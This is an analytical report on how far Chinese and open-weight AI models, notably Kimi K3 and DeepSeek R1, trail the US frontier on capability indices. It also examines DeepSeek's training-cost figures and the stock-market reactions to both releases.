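Calculating the backward-looking lag requires a date when the frontier was as good as the trailing model. Models come out every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an exact match. scaling01 describes three options. Counting from the frontier model just below the trailing model overestimates the lag, while counting from the one just above underestimates it. The third option is to fit smooth trend lines to both groups and measure the distance between them, which uses more data but can hide a real jump by the newest model.

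On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. That gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, while fitted trend lines give 2.9 months. But Artificial Analysis chooses the weights by hand, and agent tests and short programming problems make up 58% of the index. scaling01 regards the index more as a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability.

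Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 estimated one in two ways. It first predicted the score from K3's Artificial Analysis score, using the close relationship between the two indices across older models, and got 158.3. It then applied the ECI method to K3's own results, including Epoch's new test of K3 on FrontierMath, and got 155.5. K3 thus did nearly three points worse on this wider set of tests than expected from its Artificial Analysis score, a difference of about three months of progress. The lower estimate put K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitted trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

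The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months understates the uncertainty, because it only covers the choice between the two neighbouring models. K3's estimated score had a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May table, the bottom of that interval is the level OpenAI reached with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the top is the level it reached with GPT-5.5 in late April 2026. The uncertainty in the score alone therefore allows a lag of about three to seven months.

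To calculate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview either, so scaling01 converted a figure from Anthropic's version of the index into an ECI of 161. If Chinese models keep to their overall trend, one will reach 161 around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. Moonshot's own trend gives 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch. The wait from K3's release is about five months on Moonshot's trend and eight on the national one.

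| Estimate for K3 | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Estimated ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Estimated ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 |
| Forward-looking, Chinese trend | 11 |

The forward figures are longer largely because Mythos Preview was so far ahead. A backward-looking lag depends only on when the frontier passed K3's level, so it would be the same whether Mythos Preview were slightly or vastly better than K3. The same lag also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. scaling01 estimates that the length of programming task that the best models can complete now doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the best models can. If the doubling took eight months,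 it could handle tasks about 70% as long.

### What the long-run averages measure

Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the estimated ECI was near the short end of that range. Its lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index would have been the shortest ever, but that comparison is not fair because it mixes two indices.

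Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight with closed models gives shorter lags, of three months in its October 2025 estimate and four months for January to May 2026. The open-weight and Chinese groups overlap but are not the same. Meta, an American company, published some of the best open-weight models of 2024, which probably shortened the open-weight lag in a period when Chinese models were weaker.

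Epoch's rule for dating a match also favours the trailing model. For *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026), Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the latest date on which the frontier was "not significantly better". For example, Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2, while GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had scored 150.0. Going by the scores alone, K2.5 was 5.7 months behind on release. But if GPT-5's lead of 1.8 points is too small to count as significant, the frontier became significantly better only on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5, and the lag falls to 2.3 months.

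This helps to explain why Epoch's summary equates the four-month lag with an average gap of eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, even though those two models came out more than eight months apart.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covered only cybersecurity and estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks on networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On the network attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had more confidence in the short-task results because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. It also warned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open-weight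 models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The methods disagree about which of two Chinese releases was closer to the frontier. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched each record-setting open-weight model with the earliest proprietary model at the same level on the Artificial Analysis index. By that measure, V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 was 3.4. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind and rated GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. GLM-5.2 therefore looked further behind than V4 Pro on the first index but closer to the frontier on the second. A lag is hard to interpret without knowing which index it came from, and comparing lags from different months makes sense only if they come from the same index.

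### Testing K3 and R1 for a trend break

A short lag could mean that a developer has sped up or that its next model came out on schedule. A model marks a break in trend only if it beats the score predicted by the earlier trend by more than the measurement error, and its successors also stay above that trend.

K3 did not clearly pass the first part of this test on the ECI. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi wrote that its preliminary and unofficial score was "exactly on the Chinese trend line". Comparing K3 with Moonshot's own earlier models gives much the same result. In Epoch's May table, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6 in November 2025, K2.5 scored 148.2 in January and K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, a rise of about 13 points a year. Extending that line to 16 July gives 154.8. K3's estimate was 155.5, and the difference is well within its margin of error.

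This is reasonable evidence against a large break and weak evidence against a small one. The interval around K3's score is more than four points wide, so a real jump worth two months of progress could go unnoticed. Moonshot's trend line is also based on only three earlier models. K3 may have stayed on that line partly because of its size, as it has nearly three times as many parameters as K2. thezvi attributes many of K3's gains to size and expects that Moonshot won't be able to repeat such an increase soon. If so, the trend could become harder to maintain.

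K3 also continued an existing trend on the Artificial Analysis index, but there the trend was a shrinking lag. By yaroslavvb's count, the open-weight lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Both indices therefore suggest that K3 was not a sudden break, but they differ on whether the gap was already closing. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

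One possible explanation is that the Artificial Analysis index has a ceiling of 100, which slows the leaders' progress first. scaling01 tested this by stretching the scale near the ceiling, and Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak progress than the American companies. scaling01 also suggests that catching up may be easier than leading, that Chinese developers may train towards the kinds of public test the index uses, and that distillation may help them. The last two would make the index a poor guide to ability on unfamiliar work. An advantage from catching up would not, but it implies that progress slows as the follower gets close.

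R1 is easier to judge because there is a longer record. On its release day, it was about six weeks behind if it matched OpenAI's o1, as DeepSeek claimed, and 4.3 months behind if it only matched o1-preview. *How far behind are open models?*, the comparison of 17 public and private benchmarks, found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around that time. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's scale. The best Chinese score rose to about 145 by July 2025 and stayed there until December. OpenAI had already passed that level with o3, released in April, so by the start of December the lag was more than seven months. R1 brought a Chinese company unusually close to the frontier, but it did not start a lasting reduction in the gap on this measure.

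Earlier open-weight models had also caught up only with models that were no longer the best. SemiAnalysis compared several generations on a composite of four benchmarks, with each era's best result set to 100. Llama 3.1 405B finally closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, when GPT-4o was already out. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o that December, scoring 94.1 against 95.5, but OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model three months earlier.

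### Why a release looks closer than it is

A backward-looking lag is smallest on the day a model comes out, then grows by one day every day until the trailing side releases something better. When R1 came out on 20 January 2025, it was 130 days behind by the longer of the two estimates above. On 27 May, the day before DeepSeek updated it, the same model was 257 days behind. Almost all the public discussion took place soon after the release, when the lag was near its smallest. If a developer improves its best model every three months, its average lag is about a month and a half longer than its lag on release days. Epoch's day-by-day averages include this waiting time, but the estimates for K3 in its first week do not, so comparing the two makes a new model look like more of an advance than it is.

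Luck adds to the effect when several companies are trying to catch up. Suppose eight laboratories are equally good and the measured lag of each has a random error with a standard deviation of two months. The largest of eight such errors is on average about 1.4 standard deviations, so the best-looking laboratory seems about 2.8 months closer to the frontier than it is. This happens even if nobody cheats, because people are discussing the best of eight results. K3 attracted attention because it looked exceptional, and scaling01 acknowledged a similar bias in singling out the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories.

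The American frontier is also the best of several results, so luck inflates its score too. With three equally good American laboratories and the same size of error, the frontier would look about 1.7 months too advanced, and the net bias would shrink to just over one month. The correction therefore depends on the number of serious competitors on each side and on how noisy the measurement is, which favours an index based on many tests over a single leaderboard. A lucky result should fade with the same company's next model, so it can be checked later.

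Lags measured from release dates also leave out the time that companies have models before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from then would add six weeks to scaling01's forward-looking lag of 11 months. scaling01 kept the launch date because outsiders didn't know whether the February version was the same model, or when the other models in the comparison had first been available internally. Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before July, so counting from internal availability would lengthen the lag only if American companies hold their models back for longer. scaling01 suspected that they did, because of legal uncertainty over models with dangerous skills in areas such as hacking. In July scaling01 also presumed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1. That model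 was on the market about seven weeks after K3, which is consistent with the suspicion but does not prove it.

### The frontier after K3

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed K3 within days. In early September, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) summarised an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, in which Opus 5 was first and K3 tenth on Vals Index v2, a test of practical work by AI agents. Opus 5 lowered K3's rank but did not change its backward-looking lag, because K3 was already behind Fable 5.

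Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the open-weight lag at 4.4 months in mid-September. It used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that models succeed at 50% of the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Still, its estimate is close to Epoch's. Mozilla also calculated that task length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but two fitted growth rates are limited evidence for such a large conclusion.

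Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, provided the most recent figures in December 2026. Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its main index, which makes old and new scores hard to compare, so Raschka used a fixed version of its Progress Index instead. He measured each lag from the day the weights became public. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarizes his results in Japanese.

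| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By this measure R1, the most famous of the five, was further behind on release than Llama 3.1 405B, which caused no market shock. K3's lag of 95 days is about twice what scaling01 calculated from the Artificial Analysis index. Eleven days of the difference come from waiting for the weights, and most of the rest comes from using a different index.

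Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November. If K3's result had been mostly luck, its successor would probably have fallen further behind the frontier, but it came closer. This is modest evidence that Moonshot made real progress on the skills this index measures, though one better successor cannot establish a trend. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was almost six months behind, so the lag of open-weight models depends heavily on the developer.

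On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, had 337. The frontier had first reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, so the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it grew by a day each day for the next 29 days because no better open-weight model was released.

Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had predicted that open-weight models would catch up by the same date. It plotted their shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and extended the line to zero. On that day, they were still about three months behind. A straight line through a shrinking lag will always reach zero and then go below it, even if the remaining months are much harder to close than the earlier ones.

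Other recent tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Epoch's latest estimate of the overall gap is four months, but it dates from May, before K3.

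scaling01's forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026 is still open. K3.1 Pro had already equalled Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index by early November, but the forecast was about the ECI, on which K3 had looked considerably further behind.

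## Claims about training cost

The most repeated figure about R1, its supposed cost of about six million dollars, covers only the final training run of V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1. DeepSeek published the figure a month before it alarmed the markets.

### The sum in the V3 report

Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens of text, which takes most of the computing. Post-training then turns the raw model into a usable assistant. For R1, DeepSeek added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

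The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates training cost from the number of GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour), at an assumed rental price of $2 each. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules.

| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
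| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The first row is easy to recompute. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips took 3.7 days to process a trillion tokens, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. The training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 55 days.

The cost of turning V3 into R1 came out much later. Taboga cites a peer-reviewed account that put the computing for R1's reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000, or 5% of the cost of V3's run. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* presented this as the cost of training R1, but the figure leaves out the cost of training V3, which R1 was built from. Epoch AI had already noticed that public discussion often confused the two stages. The two stages together cost $5.87 million, so "six million dollars" is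 about right for the final runs behind R1.

### What the sum leaves out

DeepSeek stated in the same paragraph that the total excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, training runs that change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. This work can be expensive. For example, a team spent several months developing multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The total also excludes salaries, data collection and the chips that run the chatbot for users.

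Post-training appears to cost only $10,000, partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an early model in the R1 series, whose cost is not in the table. DeepSeek also acknowledged that V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had paid to develop. DeepSeek said it had picked up these answers by accident while collecting web pages.

The rental price is a fair way to value 55 days of chip time, since rent covers a share of the purchase price and running costs. But DeepSeek used its own cluster, and a company has to obtain the chips before it can use them. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion and that it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. That is roughly $32,000 a chip, so a cluster of 2,048 would cost around $65 million to buy.

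### Whether the run could have been so cheap

Some people doubted even the narrow figure. On 27 January 2025 Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, answered that the burden of proof was on the doubters. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By Thompson's count this takes 333 billion arithmetic operations per token, or about 4.9 × 10²⁴ for the whole training set. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do at most 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so at full speed they would have finished in about 14 days. Training reportedly took 55 days, so the chips ran at about 26% of their theoretical maximum, which is not suspiciously high.

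*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training costs to V3 and got 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's figure. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was further below DeepSeek's because it assumed a lower price per GPU-hour.

Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own inputs. Anyone can confirm V3's size from the published weights, but as Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, you can't tell from them how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. If DeepSeek had used twice as many, the run would have cost twice as much and neither check would have detected it. The checks show that the published numbers are consistent with each other and don't require extraordinary engineering.

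Other companies' disclosures make the figure more believable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists several. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100 hours for its open-weight model gpt-oss, which is less than DeepSeek reported for V3, although gpt-oss is a much smaller model. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $530,000 on the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model, using 512 H800s for three weeks. That is comparable to DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek did not disclose how much computing R1 used because the amount would reveal a larger stock of chips. The $294,000 figure, published later, counts against this, though it came from DeepSeek itself.

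### How one run came to be compared with whole budgets

On the day V3 came out, Willison compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both companies had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Meta had used 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek. Both figures cover only the final training run. The gap arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also 11 times V3's 37 billion.

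A month later the comparisons were much looser. TIME described people comparing the $6 million with the more than $100 million that OpenAI said it had spent on training GPT-4. Mercer and colleagues repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. Amodei was answering an even stronger claim, that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Each comparison used the same figure for DeepSeek and a different kind of figure for its rivals.

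| What people could compare with V3's $5.576 million | Amount | Multiple of V3's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, final run at $2 a GPU-hour | $62 million | 11 |
| GPT-4, Stanford AI Index estimate | $79 million | 14 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's own statement | over $100 million | over 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Stanford AI Index estimate | $170 million | 30 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Stanford AI Index estimate | $192 million | 34 |
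| DeepSeek's own servers, estimate by Patel and colleagues | $1.6 billion | 287 |

The table lists Llama twice because the saving is either 11-fold or 30-fold, depending on the price of an hour of chip time. If DeepSeek's model had cost a fiftieth as much as its rivals, they would have cost about $280 million each, which is more than any training run in the table. Comparisons with spending in the billions mean little here, because the same method makes DeepSeek almost 300 times as expensive as its own model, as the last row shows.

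Specialists objected at the time. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned in its subtitle against using the cost of the last training run to judge what frontier models cost. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen said that comparing DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions American firms spent was not "apples-to-apples".

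Critics most often replied with estimates from SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and they estimated $1.6 billion for servers plus $944 million to operate them. These are an outside firm's estimates, and only part of the cost belongs to V3, because the chips were also used for research, for answering users' questions and by DeepSeek's parent fund, High-Flyer. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong", but Thompson had defended it only as the price of the final run, so both can be right. The SemiAnalysis estimate is more useful for judging what it would take to build a company like DeepSeek, while DeepSeek's own figure better indicates what a well-equipped company would pay to repeat the run.

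### Was the saving on trend?

Amodei accepted the $5.6 million figure and argued that it was unremarkable. He guessed that better algorithms and chips were cutting the cost of training a model to a given standard about fourfold a year. The American models he compared with V3 were 7 to 10 months older, and he said the trend alone would make a new model of the same quality three to four times cheaper. He also thought V3 was weaker than those models, by enough to account for another factor of two in training cost. A model costing an eighth as much would therefore be "totally normal". Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $20–40 million, V3 was between 3.6 and 7.2 times cheaper. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, similarly told TIME that algorithms have always become cheaper over time.

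Amodei slightly overstates the saving that the trend predicts. If costs fall fourfold a year, a gap of 7 to 10 months gives a saving of 2.2 to 3.2 times. The factor of two for quality raises the expected saving to 4.5 to 6.3 times, which is still in the middle of the range for the actual saving.

Other estimates from around that time agree with the fourfold rate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gain from algorithms at threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same rate and adds that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, for a combined 3.9-fold. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had projected a 1,000-fold fall in five years, or about fourfold a year.

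A newer estimate is higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the statistical method behind Epoch's capabilities index. They assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F through

C = k · ln F + b,

where k is how much ability a developer gains from more compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, on the assumption that models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about six.

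The value of k is the weak point. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold falls a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall, which the researchers could not explain. Their full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement.

The table shows the savings expected for V3 at the older and newer rates, both including the 1.3-fold gain from hardware. Claude 3.5 Sonnet actually cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much to train as V3.

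| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving for a model of equal quality, 7–10 months later | Expected saving if V3 was also worth half as much compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9-fold (algorithms 3, hardware 1.3) | 2.2–3.1 times | 4.4–6.2 times |
| 7.8-fold (algorithms 6, hardware 1.3) | 3.3–5.5 times | 6.6–11 times |

With Amodei's discount for quality, V3 was on the older trend and probably behind the newer one. Without it, V3 was ahead of the older trend and close to the newer one. The result therefore depends heavily on the discount, a factor of two that Amodei introduced with "let's say" and did not measure. DeepSeek had described V3's performance as comparable to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic sells.

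Comparing V3 with GPT-4 avoids relying on either company's opinion of Sonnet. Leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 does roughly the work of three A100s, and an H800 has the same computing power as an H100, so GPT-4 took the equivalent of 18–20 million H800 hours, about seven times as many as V3. V3 was also better than GPT-4. If it matched GPT-4o, as DeepSeek claimed, the difference in ability on Ho and colleagues' scale is 0.17, which their formula converts into another factor of 2.75. The total reduction in computing is then about 19-fold in the 21 months between the two releases, or roughly fivefold a year. This estimate is rough because it combines a leak, DeepSeek's own benchmarks and an uncertain value of k, but it falls between the older and newer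 estimates of the trend.

I think Amodei and Heim were broadly right. V3 may have been ahead of the trend by a factor of two or so, since the data are too imprecise to rule that out. But a break in the trend, such as training becoming 50 times cheaper within ten months, would have required costs to fall by more than 100-fold a year, twice the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

The reinforcement-learning stage was cheap only briefly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less than a tenth as much computing for o1's reasoning training as for GPT-4o's pre-training, but developers' spending on reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a stage that costs 5% as much as pre-training would overtake it in four to six months. This supports Amodei's view that R1 appeared in a short period when several companies could afford to make a good reasoning model.

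### How much computing the leading models use

Outsiders usually have to guess what closed models cost to train, and the guesses may be too high. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is only 20 to 35 times the two estimates for V3 above (4.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.9 × 10²⁴), although the Claude models are almost two years newer and far more capable.

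The statement does not cover every Claude model. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that it is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. It may not apply to other companies either. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Still, if estimates for other closed models were also too high, DeepSeek's advantage over them in 2025 was smaller than it looked.

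Kaplan also gave reasons to doubt that the size of the pre-training run is a good guide to a model's ability. He compared models' pre-training loss (a measure of how badly the raw model predicts text) with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. Yet their scores were 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of the article. The improvement came almost entirely after pre-training, as it did when DeepSeek made R1 from V3.

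### Price per token and cost per finished task

Training cost is also a poor guide to what customers pay. R1's tokens cost about 27 times less than o1-preview's, for both input and output, which was a bigger surprise than the training cost. By Amodei's account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and was about ten times cheaper. At that pace, prices would have fallen by less than half in the four months between o1-preview and R1.

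A low price does not prove a low cost. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists told TIME that DeepSeek might be losing money on each answer, and Patel and colleagues thought it was selling at cost to gain market share. They also noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. OpenAI could charge a high price for o1 while it had little competition, so some of the 27-fold price difference was probably OpenAI's margin.

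Moonshot did not claim that K3 was unusually cheap to train. Taboga compared the token prices of K3 and its rivals with the cost of running every test in the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the full test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
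| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the whole suite was only 29% cheaper because K3 used over a third more of them. It produced about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for the models tested. It also cost more than three times as much to run as GLM-5.2 or Grok 4.5, which were somewhat weaker.

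The cost of running the suite includes the tasks that a model failed, so the cost per finished task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. K3's 29% saving therefore disappears if it finishes only about 71% as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. On easy work both models will succeed almost every time and K3 will be cheaper. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, K3 solved about 39% of the problems and the best American models solved close to 90%. If K3's attempts there also cost 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, K3 would cost about 1.6 times as much per solved problem as a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's costs and a 90% success rate.

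K3 was also slower, generating 33 tokens a second against 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it used more tokens too, a user would wait almost three times as long for the same work.

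## Stock-market reactions

Investors had to react to R1 and K3 before anyone could say with confidence what the models had cost to make or would cost to run. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large American companies weighted towards technology, fell 3.0% after R1 and 3.1% after K3. But different companies lost the most each time, and the pattern of losses across companies is better evidence of what investors thought than the size of the index's fall.

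### How an event window works

An event-window comparison measures how much a price changed from just before some news to just after it, and attributes the change to the news. A short window is less likely to include unrelated news, but it misses investors' late reactions.

The simplest method reports the raw change. A more careful one first subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway, which economists often estimate from the share's past relationship with the whole market. The "abnormal" return of company i on day t is then

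ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ).

Rᵢₜ is the share's return that day and Rₘₜ is the market's. αᵢ is the share's average return when the market doesn't move, and βᵢ is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. On 27 January 2025 the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 1.5% and Nvidia fell 17%. If Nvidia's β was 2, the market's fall accounts for three percentage points of Nvidia's loss and leaves 14 to be explained by news about Nvidia.

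Subtracting the market's fall works less well for a giant company. Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value that day, and the S&P 500 was worth roughly $50 trillion, so Nvidia alone caused more than one percentage point of the index's 1.5% fall. The subtraction therefore removes part of the effect the method is supposed to measure.

Adjusting for common patterns in share returns, including the movement of the whole market, can still change a result a good deal. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined 29 AI releases. They measured how closely each company's share price follows growth in the use of AI models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Around releases by leading developers, the companies whose shares follow AI use most closely beat those whose shares follow it least by 1.7% over five days.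 After adjustment, the lead shrank to 0.9% and the statistical evidence for it became weak.

Both methods assume that investors had not expected the news, that they understood it within the window, and that nothing else important happened to the same companies at the time. The second assumption fits R1 so poorly that Borri and colleagues list it twice, on 20 January, when it was released, and on 27 January, when the market recognized it.

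### Similar falls, different losers

Taboga compared the two releases using raw changes in closing price from the first day of each window to the last. All figures below are percentages.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World shares | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| World technology shares | −4.2 | −4.4 |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0 | −6.7 |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
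| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Tencent | +1.4 | −1.3 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Xiaomi | +0.7 | +3.9 |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1 |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0 |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8 |

Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai and its GLM models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, a year after R1's release. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in July 2026, so Taboga used futures contracts, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, that let people bet on the companies' value before a listing. He warns against comparing these contracts directly with ordinary shares, partly because trading in the contracts may be thin.

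In January 2025, companies that supply computing had the heaviest losses. Taboga interprets this as a reaction to news about how much computing AI needs. If a company could train and run a frontier-class model for a small fraction of what analysts had assumed, the analysts' forecasts of chip sales were too high. That inference followed from the cost claims, although the claims covered less than many investors believed.

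K3 came with no such claim, and it was priced close to the American models. Taboga reads its release as news that customers had one more credible supplier at an existing price, which is worst for companies that sell the same thing and little else. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted both images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares moved much less.

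K3's tokens cost more than GLM-5.2's, so Moonshot was not undercutting Zhipu. According to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* (2026), Goldman Sachs attributed the falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares to worries about unstable prices and whether any Chinese developer could keep its lead.

### Problems with the K3 window

The falls in the indices are nearly identical partly because Taboga's window for R1 covers one trading day and his window for K3 covers two. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026), the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.5% on Friday 17 July, so about half of the 3.1% fall in the K3 window must have come on Thursday. Part of Thursday's trading took place before K3 was out, since Bloomberg's report from Beijing dated the release to Friday, which began there at noon on Thursday in New York.

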